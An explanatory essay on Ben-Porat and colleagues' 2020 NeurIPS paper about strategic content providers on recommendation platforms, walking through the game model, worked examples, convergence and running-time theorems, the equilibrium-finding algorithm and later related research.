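# Omer Ben-Porat on how recommendation platforms can coordinate their content providers

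## The problem and the model

Omer Ben-Porat is an assistant professor at the Technion, the Israel Institute of Technology in Haifa. His research combines machine learning and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. He received his doctorate there in 2020, according to his Technion biography, and joined the faculty in 2022. In *Content Provider Dynamics and Coordination in Recommendation Ecosystems*, a 2020 paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz studied what happens when people decide what to write or film according to what a platform's recommendations will earn them. They proved that these choices always settle, though sometimes only after a very long time, and that a platform could quickly compute a stable assignment of people to topics.

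"Platform" here means a recommender system and the company that runs it, such as YouTube, Medium or Spotify. A "provider" is a person or firm that makes content for the platform; the 2020 paper also uses "author" and "player".

For a long time, research on recommender systems focused on predicting what users like, as in the Netflix Prize contest. That work takes the catalogue as given. On YouTube or Medium, however, the catalogue depends on what providers choose to make, and part of their income (advertising, affiliate marketing, sponsorship, merchandise) depends on how often the platform shows their work. A provider who gets too little exposure may switch to another subject or leave the platform. Readers of the old subject then have less to choose from, and better matching cannot replace the missing content.

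The 2020 paper is theoretical and has no data on whether providers behave like this, but economists have found that money does affect their choice of subject. *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization* covers a large Chinese portal that began giving participating bloggers half of the advertising revenue from their blogs in September 2007. Across 4.4 million posts, the share of popular content on participants' blogs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to non-participants' blogs. Kerkhof (2024), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, found the opposite effect in data on more than 15,000 German YouTubers. Once they could place more advertising breaks in a video, they cut mainstream content by about 20 percentage points and moved towards niches, plausibly because viewers annoyed by advertisements can easily leave for a competitor with similar videos. In the 2020 paper's model,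 earnings can lead a provider either towards subjects with a large audience or away from crowded ones.

### The game

Ben-Porat and his co-authors describe their game in terms of blogs. There is a fixed set of providers and a fixed, finite list of topics. Each provider owns one blog and chooses one topic for it. The rest of the situation comes down to a few numbers:

- **Demand**, D(k), is the share of readers who want content on topic k. Everyone knows these shares.
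- **Quality**, Q(j,k), is a number from 0 to 1 for how relevant and attractive provider j's blog would be on topic k. A provider can be excellent on economics and hopeless on sport.
- **The conversion rate**, C(j,k), also from 0 to 1, is what provider j earns from each reader on topic k.

The platform follows a simple rule. On each topic it shows every reader the blog with the highest quality, and if several blogs tie for the top it picks among them at random, so that each gets an equal share of the readers on average. A provider among the best on topic k therefore earns

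D(k) × C(j,k) ÷ (number of providers tied for the top on k)

and everyone else on that topic earns nothing. Competition under this rule is harsh and rather peculiar. A slightly worse rival costs a provider nothing at all, an equal one takes half the readers, and a slightly better one takes all of them.

Reader welfare, which the paper calls social welfare, is the average quality that readers receive. It is the sum, over all topics, of D(k) times the best quality available on that topic. A topic that nobody writes about contributes zero. The measure ignores what providers earn. A reviewer complained about this, and the authors "entirely" agreed in the reply that NeurIPS published with the paper. They added that measuring the welfare of everybody on a platform was a problem well beyond their paper.

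In an equilibrium, each provider chooses one topic and none can gain by switching alone. This is called a *pure* Nash equilibrium because each player settles on one action instead of randomising among several. Many games have no such equilibrium. Another reviewer asked why providers should not mix topics and see how each one does, and the authors answered that bloggers and video makers tend to keep to one or two niches. The meta-review, which gave the grounds for accepting the paper (NeurIPS, 2020), praised the theory but found this defence unsatisfactory.

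In the 2020 game a pure equilibrium always exists, given one condition, the quality-conversion assumption. It requires that on any topic, a provider whose quality is at least as high as another's also has a conversion rate at least as high:

if Q(j₁,k) ≥ Q(j₂,k), then C(j₁,k) ≥ C(j₂,k).

Two special cases satisfy it automatically. If C = 1 everywhere, every reader is worth the same, and providers earn by exposure, meaning how often the platform shows their work. If C = Q, a reader is worth more to a provider whose content is better, so providers earn by engagement. In this second case, the providers' total earnings equal reader welfare, because the tied providers on each topic split D(k) times the best quality.

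The assumption compares providers within a topic. It doesn't limit how much one topic pays relative to another, so a topic may pay well per reader even if every provider writes about it badly.

### Two providers, two topics

An example from the paper shows how much damage that can do. Topic 1 attracts 3/5 of readers and topic 2 the remaining 2/5. On topic 1, provider 1 has quality 1 and provider 2 has quality 2/3. On topic 2 both have quality 1/3. A reader of topic 1 is worth 1/3 to provider 1 and 1/5 to provider 2, while a reader of topic 2 is worth 1 to either of them. There are four possible outcomes, written with provider 1's topic first:

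| Topics chosen | Provider 1 earns | Provider 2 earns | Reader welfare | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1/5 | 0 | 0.60 | no |
| (1,2) | 1/5 | 2/5 | 0.73 | yes |
| (2,1) | 2/5 | 3/25 | 0.53 | no |
| (2,2) | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0.13 | yes |

Under (1,2), neither provider can gain by moving. Provider 1 is alone on topic 1 and earns 3/5 × 1/3 = 1/5. If it moved to topic 2, it would tie with provider 2 and earn 2/5 × 1 ÷ 2, which is also 1/5. Provider 2 earns 2/5 and would earn nothing on topic 1, where provider 1 is better.

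In (2,2), the providers tie on topic 2 and earn 1/5 each. Provider 1 would still earn 1/5 if it switched to topic 1, and provider 2 would earn only 3/5 × 1/5 = 3/25. Neither gains by switching, so (2,2) is also an equilibrium.

Readers' welfare under (1,2) is 3/5 × 1 + 2/5 × 1/3 = 11/15, or about 0.73. Under (2,2) nobody covers topic 1, so welfare falls to 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15, or about 0.13. Three-fifths of the readers get nothing, even though one provider could serve them perfectly without losing anything.

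The example has both equilibria only because provider 1 is exactly indifferent. If topic 1 paid provider 1 slightly more than 1/3 per reader, only (1,2) would be an equilibrium. If it paid slightly less, only (2,2) would be, and a platform that merely suggested topic 1 would be asking provider 1 to accept a loss. The bad equilibrium exists because topic 2 pays so much per reader. With C = 1 or C = Q, provider 1 would earn 3/5 on topic 1, far more than it could earn on topic 2, and the bad equilibrium would disappear.

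### Where the model comes from

The game began as a model of web search. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) wanted to test the probability ranking principle, the standard rule that search engines should rank documents by how likely they are to be relevant. The principle treats documents as fixed, but real publishers rewrite their pages to rank higher. In their model, each publisher picks a topic, and the document ranked first gets all of that topic's readers. Publishers who tie split the readers equally. A second version adds a matrix of writing qualities. They also assumed that a publisher's payoff equals the benefit the reader gets, which is C = Q in the terms of the 2020 paper.

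*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz, 2018; AAAI 2019) uses the same game to compare paying providers by exposure with paying them by engagement. In the paper's example, three topics have demand 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Provider 2 is far better on topic 1 and takes it, which leaves provider 1 to choose between topic 2 (quality 0.4) and topic 3 (quality 0.8). If paid by exposure, provider 1 takes topic 2, since 0.3 is more than 0.2. If paid by engagement, it takes topic 3, since 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 is more than 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. This choice leaves readers slightly better off, with welfare of 0.61 instead of 0.57.

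The 2020 paper replaced these two earning rules with any conversion rates that satisfy the quality-conversion assumption, and changed the setting from search engines to recommendation.

### What the model leaves out

The largest gap between the paper's introduction and its mathematics is that providers in the game cannot leave. In the introduction, Ben-Porat and colleagues warn that unsatisfied providers might "even abandon" a platform. Yet Provider 2 earns nothing under (1,1) and can respond only by switching topic. In the discussion section, Ben-Porat and colleagues list providers who join and leave among the real-world matters they neglect, along with demand that shifts over time and providers who make several kinds of content. Ben-Porat helped model departure in other papers, using different mathematics.

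The analysis also assumes that every number in the game is known, including how good each provider would be on topics it has never tried. The authors call this unrealistic and expect missing information only to make the problems worse. That may well be right, but they do not prove it. The game also has no switching costs and no way for a provider to raise quality by working harder.

The list of topics is also a simplification. In *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024) place the 2020 paper among early models in which providers pick from a finite catalogue, and note that later models let providers vary their content continuously.

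In the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published, one reviewer made a more basic complaint about the platform. The reviewer saw "no real connection" to recommender systems because the paper assumes "a trivial model of recommendation", in which the platform knows all the qualities and always picks the highest. This description of the model is fair, since the game starts after the platform has solved everything that is hard about recommending. The authors chose this rule because they wanted to study the prevailing practice of showing people the best-fitting content, and because cleverer rules designed with providers' incentives in mind might knowingly give some readers something worse. In their reply to the reviewer, they defended the broader point that a platform acts as a mediator in a market and can repair some of the market's inefficiencies, but conceded that their theorems "cannot be applied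 as-is".

It is less clear whether showing the best match is a good rule once providers react to it. Ben Basat and colleagues found that readers can lose up to half of the achievable welfare under this rule, even with C = Q. Suppose one provider writes well on two topics and another writes well on only one of them. If the first is slightly better on the shared topic and prefers it, the second gets no readers and the other topic goes uncovered. For two providers, they showed that a coin toss between blogs of nearly equal quality improves the worst case, because the versatile provider would then have to share the contested topic and so has a reason to take the empty one.

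Acharya and colleagues reached a conclusion more favourable to the simple rule. In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, including film ratings and Amazon music reviews, they varied how much randomness the platform added to its choices. With less randomness, providers specialised more, and both providers and users did better. The two results do not really contradict each other, because in Acharya and colleagues' model every provider can make every kind of content equally well, so no versatile provider can crowd out a specialist.

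The rule also lets the platform show only one item per topic. That suits a voice assistant, which reads out a single answer, better than it suits a page of results. Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, rewarded publishers at every rank, with smaller rewards for lower ranks, and had the search engine favour variety as well as relevance. They found that an equilibrium need not exist under two representative methods of diversifying results. The equilibrium guaranteed in the 2020 game may therefore not carry over to platforms that rank for variety, though their result doesn't show which change matters most, because they changed the ranking, the rewards and the range of possible documents together.

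## What happens when providers adjust on their own

Suppose the platform suggests nothing and every provider simply follows the money. Ben-Porat and colleagues model this as better-response dynamics, which work as follows:

1. The providers start on any topics at all.
2. One provider who could earn strictly more on another topic switches to it. The new topic only has to pay more than the present one. It need not be the best on offer.
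3. Another provider, or the same one again, does likewise, given where everybody now stands.
4. The process stops when it reaches an equilibrium.

The order of moves can matter a great deal, even when each provider moves only to earn more. In the two-provider example above, suppose both providers start on topic 1. If provider 2, who earns nothing there, moves first, it goes to topic 2 and the process ends with reader welfare of 0.73. If provider 1 moves first, it also goes to topic 2, where it gets 2/5 instead of 1/5. Provider 2 is then alone on topic 1 with 3/25, so it follows to topic 2 to get 1/5. Both end up on topic 2, and reader welfare is 0.13.

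### Why the process always stops

Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper shows that, under the quality-conversion assumption, every better-response process ends in an equilibrium, regardless of where providers start or the order in which they move. Most games have no such guarantee. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) cites work by Wiese and Heinrich on games with random payoffs. When players in these games always switch to their best option, the share of games that settle goes to zero as the number of players or strategies grows.

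Game theorists usually prove convergence with a potential function, which gives every possible assignment of topics a number. When a provider moves, that number changes by exactly as much as the provider's earnings. It rises at every step, so the process can never return to an earlier assignment. In their earlier paper, Ben-Porat and his co-authors showed that this game has no such function, and they proved convergence for C = 1 and for C = Q with two different arguments. The 2020 proof covers both cases, and every other case the assumption allows, by ruling out cycles directly.

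P providers can be assigned to T topics in a finite number of ways, T^P, so a process that never stopped would have to return to an assignment it had left. If it does, we can follow the providers around the cycle.

The best quality on each topic must stay the same throughout the cycle. Ben-Porat and colleagues rank the topics by demand multiplied by the most any provider earns per reader there during the cycle. The best quality on a topic can fall only when the only provider offering it leaves. If that quality was at its peak, the provider was, by the assumption, earning the topic's maximum, and so will leave only for a topic higher in the ranking. No topic ranks above the highest, so the best quality there never falls from its peak, and because a cycle must return to its start, it never rises either. The same result is then extended down the ranking one topic at a time, with a counting argument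 much like the one that finishes the proof.

A newcomer to any topic must therefore match the quality of the topic's best providers. A better newcomer would raise the topic's highest quality, and a worse one would earn nothing and have no reason to join.

Now take a topic k that somebody joins during the cycle, and let m be the smallest number of providers tied at its top at any point. The number goes up and has to come down again, so at some point it drops from m + 1 to m. The provider who leaves at that moment was earning

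D(k) × C(k) ÷ (m + 1),

where C(k) is the conversion rate of everyone at the top, since under the assumption equal quality means an equal rate. It left for higher earnings on some topic k′. There it had to tie with at least m′ others, m′ being the smallest number tied on k′, so it now earns at most D(k′) × C(k′) ÷ (m′ + 1). This value is therefore strictly higher for k′ than for k. But somebody has now joined k′, so the same reasoning leads to another topic with a higher value still, and so on without end. Each topic has only one such value, and T topics cannot supply T + 1 rising ones. So there is no cycle.

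### A cycle without the assumption

The paper's appendix gives an example in which the quality-conversion assumption fails and three providers keep switching among three topics forever. Demand is the same for each topic. The table lists each provider's quality, then its conversion rate, and omits scaling factors that do not affect anyone's choices.

| | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
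| Provider 1 | 1, 10 | 10, 1 | 10, 5 |
| Provider 2 | 10, 1 | 1, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Provider 3 | 0, 0 | 5, 1 | 5, 5 |

On topic 1, provider 2 writes ten times as well as provider 1 but earns a tenth as much per reader. On topic 2 their positions are reversed. Starting from (2,1,3), meaning provider 1 on topic 2, provider 2 on topic 1 and provider 3 on topic 3, the moves are:

| Move | Mover's earnings | Topics afterwards |
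|---|---|---|
| Provider 1 to topic 3 | 1 → 5 | (3,1,3) |
| Provider 2 to topic 2 | 1 → 10 | (3,2,3) |
| Provider 3 to topic 2 | 0 → 1 | (3,2,2) |
| Provider 1 to topic 1 | 5 → 10 | (1,2,2) |
| Provider 2 to topic 1 | 0 → 1 | (1,1,2) |
| Provider 1 to topic 2 | 0 → 1 | (2,1,2) |
| Provider 3 to topic 3 | 0 → 5 | (2,1,3) |

After seven moves, everyone is back at the start. The cycle continues because a provider with good content and poor earnings can drive out one with poor content and good earnings. This situation is plausible, since a health blog that sells supplements may well earn more per reader than a careful one.

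Without the assumption, providers may go round forever, but the example doesn't show that they must. The game has equilibria at (1,2,3) and (3,1,2), and the providers come within one move of them. On the sixth move, provider 1 chooses a topic with a payoff of 1 when topic 3 would give it 5. If it had chosen topic 3, the providers would have been at (3,1,2) and the process would have stopped. Ben-Porat and colleagues mention that in a related model, a platform can prevent endless cycling by adding randomness to its recommendations in a particular way. They leave open whether that would work here without too much harm to readers.

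### How long it can take

Theorem 2 concerns speed. For P providers and T topics, there are games that satisfy the assumption and in which some better-response process lasts at least

((T − 2) ÷ P + 1)^P

steps. The authors prove this by building such a game. Their small version has three providers and five topics with equal demand, and conversion rates equal quality. In units of 1/15, the qualities are:

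| | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 | Topic 4 | Topic 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Provider 2 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Provider 3 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

Topic 1 is a fallback on which all three providers are equally bad. On every other topic, provider 3 beats provider 2 and provider 2 beats provider 1. From topic 2 onwards, the numbers rise from left to right for provider 1, keep rising from right to left for provider 2, and then rise from left to right again for provider 3.

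Everyone starts on topic 1. Provider 1 *advances* through topics 2, 3, 4 and 5, earning a little more each time. Then provider 2 moves to topic 5 and *dislodges* provider 1, who now earns nothing and *withdraws* to topic 1. Provider 1 starts again, but can advance only as far as topic 4. Provider 2 follows it there, because it earns slightly more on topic 4 than on topic 5, and provider 1 withdraws once more. This continues until provider 2 has worked its way down to topic 2, after 18 moves in all. Provider 3 then makes its first move, to topic 2, and provider 2 withdraws to topic 1. The two weaker providers repeat the same process on topics 3, 4 and 5. By the time provider 3 reaches topic 5, there have been 48 moves: 4 by provider 3, 14 by provider 2 and 30 by provider 1. The count ends there, although the providers have not reached an equilibrium.

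The same pattern works for any number of providers. Let f(p,s) be the number of moves that p providers make over s topics, not counting the refuge. The weaker p − 1 providers first go through their full routine on all s topics. The strongest provider then dislodges the next strongest, who withdraws, and everybody starts over with one topic fewer. Hence

f(p,s) = f(p,s−1) + f(p−1,s) + 2, with f(1,s) = s and f(p,0) = 0.

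The formula in the theorem is a simplified lower bound, and it understates the length of these processes considerably. Computing the exact counts from the recurrence gives:

| Providers | Topics | Moves in the construction | Bound in Theorem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 48 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 376 | about 19 |
| 10 | 11 | 277,132 | about 613 |
| 20 | 21 | about 207 billion | about 632,000 |

At one switch a day, ten providers would need more than 750 years.

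The paper describes this growth as exponential in the number of topics, but that holds only if the number of providers increases too. With a fixed number of providers P, no process can be exponentially long in the number of topics T, because a process never visits the same assignment twice and there are only T^P assignments. With three providers, the length of the process in the paper's construction grows roughly as the cube of T, which still comes to 182,000 moves for 101 topics. If T is fixed and P grows, the bound levels off and never exceeds e^(T−2). Two of the paper's reviewers pointed out that the bound is not exponential in P in that case. The main text does say that P and T must be of similar size for the length to be exponential in P.

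### Would real providers be this slow?

Theorem 2 shows that a slow process exists, but not how common slow processes are. The one in the proof requires providers to behave oddly. Provider 1 starts by trying topics 2, 3 and 4, even though topic 5 is available throughout and has a higher payoff than any of them. If every provider always took its best available topic, the 48-move example would end within four moves, regardless of the order in which they moved. Provider 3 would go to topic 5 and provider 2 to topic 2, and both would stay there. Provider 1 would end up on topic 4, possibly after a brief stay on topic 5.

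The gains are also small. After its first move to topic 5, provider 2 changes subject three times for increases of 12 to 17 per cent, and provider 3 later switches for increases of 8 to 10 per cent. A blogger who had to win a new audience each time would probably not switch for so little. This reluctance would not undermine Theorem 1, since a process made up only of large improvements is still a better-response process and still has to stop. It might stop slightly short of an equilibrium, with small gains still available.

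The reviewers had similar doubts. One asked why the paper studied better responses rather than best responses, and whether best responses always settle in a polynomial number of steps, meaning a number that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. The same reviewer wondered whether no-regret learning, in which providers learn from their past results over many rounds, would be more natural. Another thought better-response dynamics were unrealistic because providers would need to know a lot about demand and conversion rates, and called the exponential running time expected and "somewhat meaningless". The meta-reviewer also found Ben-Porat and colleagues' reply about the dynamics unsatisfactory.

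The paper justifies using better responses on the grounds that they assume very little about how providers behave. This generality strengthens Theorem 1. Best responses are a special case of better responses, so the guarantee covers them too, along with any mixture of careful and careless improvement. The same generality weakens Theorem 2, because allowing more kinds of behaviour makes it easier to find one that is slow. The paper does not establish how long best responses can take.

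Results from other games don't settle the matter. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* also reports a class of random games in which better responses reach an equilibrium with high probability, if there is one, while best responses fail to. For two-sided matching markets, *Paths to stable allocations* (2012) proves that best responses in random order generally take exponential time, but polynomial time on average when the two sides' preferences are correlated. That is mildly encouraging for the case C = Q, where providers and readers both gain from higher quality. Ferdowsian, Niederle and Yariv (2025) studied firms that make offers to workers without central coordination, and found that players who think strategically reach a stable outcome much faster than players who naively best-respond. Even when some sequences of strategy changes are long, a short one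 may exist. For congestion games with priorities, which are closely related to this game, Takazawa's *A Unified Model of Congestion Games with Priorities* (2024) restates a 2008 result that one can construct an equilibrium in a polynomial number of strategy changes.

Ben-Porat and colleagues conclude that recommender systems "are not self-regulated markets". Theorem 2 alone only weakly supports this, because it shows that a platform cannot rely on its providers to settle quickly, but not that they will be slow. The two-provider example is stronger support, since its providers can settle on the worse equilibrium within two moves.

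### Later results in other models

Later research has mostly replaced the list of topics with a continuous space, in which a provider can shift its content a little at a time. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each provider has an original document it would prefer to publish and incurs a penalty for departing from it. The provider's payoff is its chance of being shown first minus that penalty.

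Here the rule of always showing the best match no longer guarantees an equilibrium. Suppose two providers start with the same document, far from what readers want, and moving all the way to what readers want would cost more than half the value of being shown. If both keep the original document, either can win every reader by moving slightly. If only one moves all the way, it would do better to move halfway, since it would still win every reader. If both move all the way, each gets half the readers, who are worth less than the cost of moving, so each would do better to return to its original document. The paper proves that no other pair of positions is stable either. This undercutting doesn't arise in the 2020 game, where a provider cannot make its content slightly more relevant to win a topic.

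Madmon and colleagues tried two gentler rules. A softmax rule gives closer documents a larger share of exposure but still gives the others some. Providers can cycle under this rule, though in simulations they nearly always settled. A linear rule, which bases exposure on how much closer a provider is than its average rival, has a potential function, so better responses always converge as long as each move gains more than some fixed minimum. But the linear rule becomes less sensitive to content as the number of providers grows. With squared distance and a cost factor of 0.5, each provider ends up halfway between its original document and what readers want when there are two providers, but only a sixth of the way there when there are ten.

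*On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2024) partly answers the reviewer's question about no-regret learning. A provider's regret is how much more it would have earned by sticking to the best single choice throughout, against the same rivals. Under no-regret learning, the average regret per round shrinks to zero. The paper covers rules that divide exposure in proportion to a score that falls with distance. If the score is a concave function of distance, so that it drops ever more steeply as distance grows, the providers' average documents approach an equilibrium. The softmax rule does not meet this condition.

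This result doesn't apply to the 2020 game because topics such as economics and sport can't be averaged, whereas the average of two documents in the continuous model is another document. In games generally, no-regret learning leads only to a correlated equilibrium, a looser kind of stability in which providers may keep changing their content.

The same paper reports how long convergence took in 500 simulated runs for each setting. Convergence took longer with more providers, and much longer when content could vary along more dimensions. It was faster when readers had a wider range of needs, probably because providers then spread out and stopped competing for the same readers.

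*Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in AI systems that answer a question and cite their sources. Providers compete to be close to the answer, which changes with what they write. In simulations with five providers and a limit of 1,000 rounds, providers making better responses almost never settled when the closest source got all the credit. A linear rule for dividing credit guarantees convergence, but only if the system draws on every provider's document. Under both the linear and softmax rules, the providers that settled did so faster when the system used all the documents than when it used only the few closest to the question.

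Reinman and colleagues likewise show how to design ranking rules that guarantee an equilibrium when search results are diversified. None of these papers limits the number of moves in the 2020 game.

The papers also reach different conclusions about whether readers benefit when providers settle. In the 2023 simulations, a well-tuned softmax rule served readers better than always showing the best match, whose instability hurt them over time. Dekel and colleagues found the reverse in most of their settings. Giving all the credit to the closest source produced more relevant answers and citations, even though the providers hardly ever settled. But when the system wrote its answers entirely from the providers' documents, this rule produced less relevant answers than the other two.

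## Suggesting topics to providers

A platform that suggests topics to providers could choose the assignment that benefits readers most or one that providers will stick to. Ben-Porat and colleagues show how to compute both, but the two usually differ.

The best assignment for readers is easier to find. Reader welfare counts only the best blog on each topic, so a second provider on a topic adds nothing. The platform can therefore give each pairing of a provider j with a topic k the weight Q(j,k) × D(k), then choose the pairs with the highest total weight, using no provider or topic twice. This is a standard problem called maximum-weight matching, which the Hungarian algorithm solves in a number of steps that grows with the cube of P or T, whichever is larger. In the two-provider example, the weights on topic 1 are 0.60 for provider 1 and 0.40 for provider 2, and both have 0.13 on topic 2. The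 best matching is therefore (1,2), with welfare of 0.73.

These weights don't account for what providers earn, so a provider matched to a poorly paid topic may switch to another. An equilibrium avoids this because no provider can earn more by switching on its own, but it may serve readers badly.

### Computing an equilibrium

The paper's Algorithm 1 finds an equilibrium without simulating the providers' moves. It adds places on topics one at a time and puts off deciding who gets them. Each round has four steps:

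1. For every open topic, find the unassigned providers with the highest quality on it.
2. Calculate what one of them would earn if the topic had one more place than it has now, which is D(k) × C(j,k) ÷ (places so far + 1). Choose the topic where this figure is highest.
3. Add a place on that topic, with its top-quality providers as the candidates.
4. Look for a group of places that has exactly as many candidates as places. The paper calls this a *saturated set*. If there are any, take the largest, give each candidate one of the places and close those topics.

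After P rounds every provider has a topic. The algorithm waits for a saturated set because a place with two candidates could go to either of them, and one of them may be the only candidate for another place. Once three places have only three candidates among them, each of those candidates must take one of the three places.

Theorem 3 states that the result is an equilibrium under the quality-conversion assumption. The figure in step 2 never rises from one round to the next, because topics close or become more crowded, and the best unassigned providers never have a higher conversion rate than those already assigned. Each provider earns at least the figure for the round in which it received its place. If it switched to a topic that had closed in an earlier round, it would earn nothing, because all the top-quality candidates for that topic received places then and this provider has lower quality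 there. If the topic was still open, the algorithm had already checked that an extra place there would earn no more.

To find the largest saturated set, the algorithm first matches each place to a different candidate. It then starts from the unmatched providers and traces which places they could take, either directly or by displacing someone who could take another place. The set consists of the places that no such chain can reach.

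The running time grows at most in proportion to P^2.5 × T. For 20 providers and 21 topics, that is about 38,000 steps, up to a constant factor, compared with the 207 billion moves that unaided providers could make. This bound applies when there are at least as many topics as providers. If there are fewer, topics with no demand are added until the numbers match, and the bound becomes P^3.5. With a million providers, P^3.5 is 10^21, so a platform that large would probably have to divide the problem up or settle for an approximation.

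### Stable but bad for readers

Algorithm 1 does not take reader welfare into account. Under the paper's definitions, in round one of the two-provider example, topic 2 would yield 2/5 and topic 1 would yield 1/5, so the algorithm adds a place on topic 2, for which both providers are candidates. In round two, a second place on topic 2 and a first place on topic 1 would each yield 1/5, and the paper does not specify how to break the tie. If the algorithm chooses topic 1, provider 1 is the only candidate there, and the result is (1,2) with welfare of 0.73. If it chooses topic 2, both providers end up there and welfare is 0.13.

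Suggestions cannot help if provider 1's conversion rate on topic 1 is below 1/3, because (2,2) is then the only equilibrium. At a rate of 0.3, by the same definitions, provider 1 would earn 0.18 on topic 1 and 0.20 by sharing topic 2 with provider 2. A payment of slightly more than 0.02 would keep it on topic 1 and raise reader welfare by 0.6, but the model doesn't include payments from the platform.

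In the paper's appendix, Ben-Porat and colleagues measure how much reader welfare can differ between equilibria. Their measure, the price of correlation, is welfare in the best equilibrium divided by welfare in the worst. In Proposition 1, one topic has demand 1 − ε and the other has demand ε, where ε is small. With ε = 0.01, provider 1 writes perfectly on both topics, while provider 2 writes perfectly on the small topic but has quality 0.01 on the large one. The large topic pays so little per reader that provider 1 earns 0.01 on either topic if it has the topic to itself. If provider 1 takes the large topic and provider 2 the small one, welfare is 1. If they swap, welfare is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199, and neither gains by moving alone to the other topic. The ratio is about 50, and it grows without limit as ε shrinks.

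Algorithm 1 happens to find the good equilibrium in this case, however it breaks ties. It does not always do so, even when there are no ties to break. In the following example, which is not in the paper but follows its definitions, each cell gives a provider's quality and then its conversion rate:

| | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Provider 1 | 1, 0.1 | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
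| Provider 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.4 |

There are two equilibria, in which any provider that switched topics would earn less. In (1,2), the providers earn 0.06 and 0.10, and reader welfare is 0.8. In (2,3), they earn 0.10 and 0.08, and welfare is 0.4. Algorithm 1 always returns (2,3), because it first adds a place on topic 2, which pays 0.10, and then one on topic 3, which pays 0.08. Without the algorithm, providers can reach the equilibrium with higher welfare: if both start on topic 1 and provider 2 moves first, to its best option, they reach (1,2) in one move. Shifting more of the demand to topic 1, while keeping earnings in the same proportions, can make the welfare gap arbitrarily large.

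One reviewer of the paper by Ben-Porat and colleagues wrote that social welfare "disappears" from its two main results, and another complained that the paper never compares the welfare of the equilibria providers reach on their own with the welfare of the equilibrium the algorithm computes. The researchers do not show how to find the equilibrium that is best for readers, and they list this as an open question.

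Later papers have mostly studied different questions, and the three described here do not solve the problem that the 2020 paper left open. *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (2023) redesigns the rewards that providers receive, aiming to guarantee an equilibrium and maximize reader welfare there. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (2023) drops the requirement of an equilibrium and bounds the average loss of welfare while providers keep adjusting. The bound shrinks slowly as the platform recommends more items to each reader. In *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026), providers choose how much quality to pay for instead of choosing a topic.

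### Stable marriages and crowded roads

The example in the table has two equilibria because the providers tie on topic 2. If no two providers had the same quality on any topic, and no provider were indifferent between topics, there would be only one equilibrium, except that providers who earn nothing might choose different topics. In every equilibrium, the topic that would pay its best provider the most goes to that provider, because nobody can displace it and no other topic would pay it as much. The same argument then applies to the remaining providers and topics. Suggestions could therefore get providers to the equilibrium sooner but could not change what readers receive. Exact ties may be rare in practice, but a platform's quality scores may well be too coarse to separate similar providers.

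Ben-Porat and colleagues point out that without ties in quality, the game is essentially a stable marriage problem. The standard method for such problems is deferred acceptance, in which each provider applies to the topic with the highest payoff for it, the best applicant for each topic is provisionally accepted, and the rejected providers apply to their next choice. A reviewer noted that this would find an equilibrium, so all the complications of Algorithm 1 come from ties. Giving each topic several places, as when a hospital hires several doctors, would not solve the problem, because the better provider on a topic takes all the readers, whereas a hospital can employ a good doctor and a mediocre one together.

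At the other extreme, if all providers are equally good at every topic, their conversion rates on each topic must also be equal. The game is then a congestion game, in which a choice becomes less rewarding as more players make it. Altman (2012) had already modelled content providers this way in *In Which Content to Specialize?*, showing that an equilibrium exists and that providers reach one in finitely many moves. He found that an equilibrium still exists when earnings on a topic differ between providers, as long as crowding reduces earnings, but his guarantee that providers' moves settle then covers only the case of two types of content. His model doesn't rank providers by quality, so a poor provider takes the same share of an audience as a good one.

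In congestion games with priorities, which Ackermann and colleagues introduced in 2007, higher-priority players displace lower-priority ones, and those with equal priority share. In the 2020 game, quality sets the priorities. The 2008 result that Takazawa restates already gave a fast way to construct an equilibrium in such games, so finding one quickly was not new in 2020. The 2020 paper is more distinctive for its guarantee that every better-response process converges under the quality-conversion assumption, and for its use of saturated sets.

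### Getting providers to follow

For real platforms, Ben-Porat and colleagues propose a feature modelled on Amazon's product recommendations: "you wrote this, would you also be interested in writing on that?" A platform could recommend topics directly or nudge providers to experiment. They insist that the platform should not dictate topics, and should suggest only those that a provider can write about competently and profitably. In 2020 they knew of few precedents and cited only a YouTube lesson for creators on finding a niche. They call such efforts "sporadic" and "primitive".

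The feature fits the model rather awkwardly, because providers in the game already know all the numbers and a suggestion can only tell them what the others are going to do. Real providers know much less, and *Content Prompting* (Prasad, Mladenov and Boutilier, 2023) starts from that fact. In its model, developed at Google Research, each provider has beliefs about its own skill and its likely audience, and makes whatever content it expects to do best. A provider that underestimates itself on a good topic may never try it, and so never discover the mistake.

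The platform can then send a *prompt*, a suggestion combined with a promise of a minimum audience. The more a provider trusts the platform, the more the promise changes its expectations. If trust is too low, the platform first promises the audience that the provider already gets, and keeps delivering it until trust rises. Some providers think so little of their ability on a topic that no promise would persuade them, so the platform may have to lead them to that topic in stages. For example, success with snorkelling videos might convince a provider that it could also make scuba videos.

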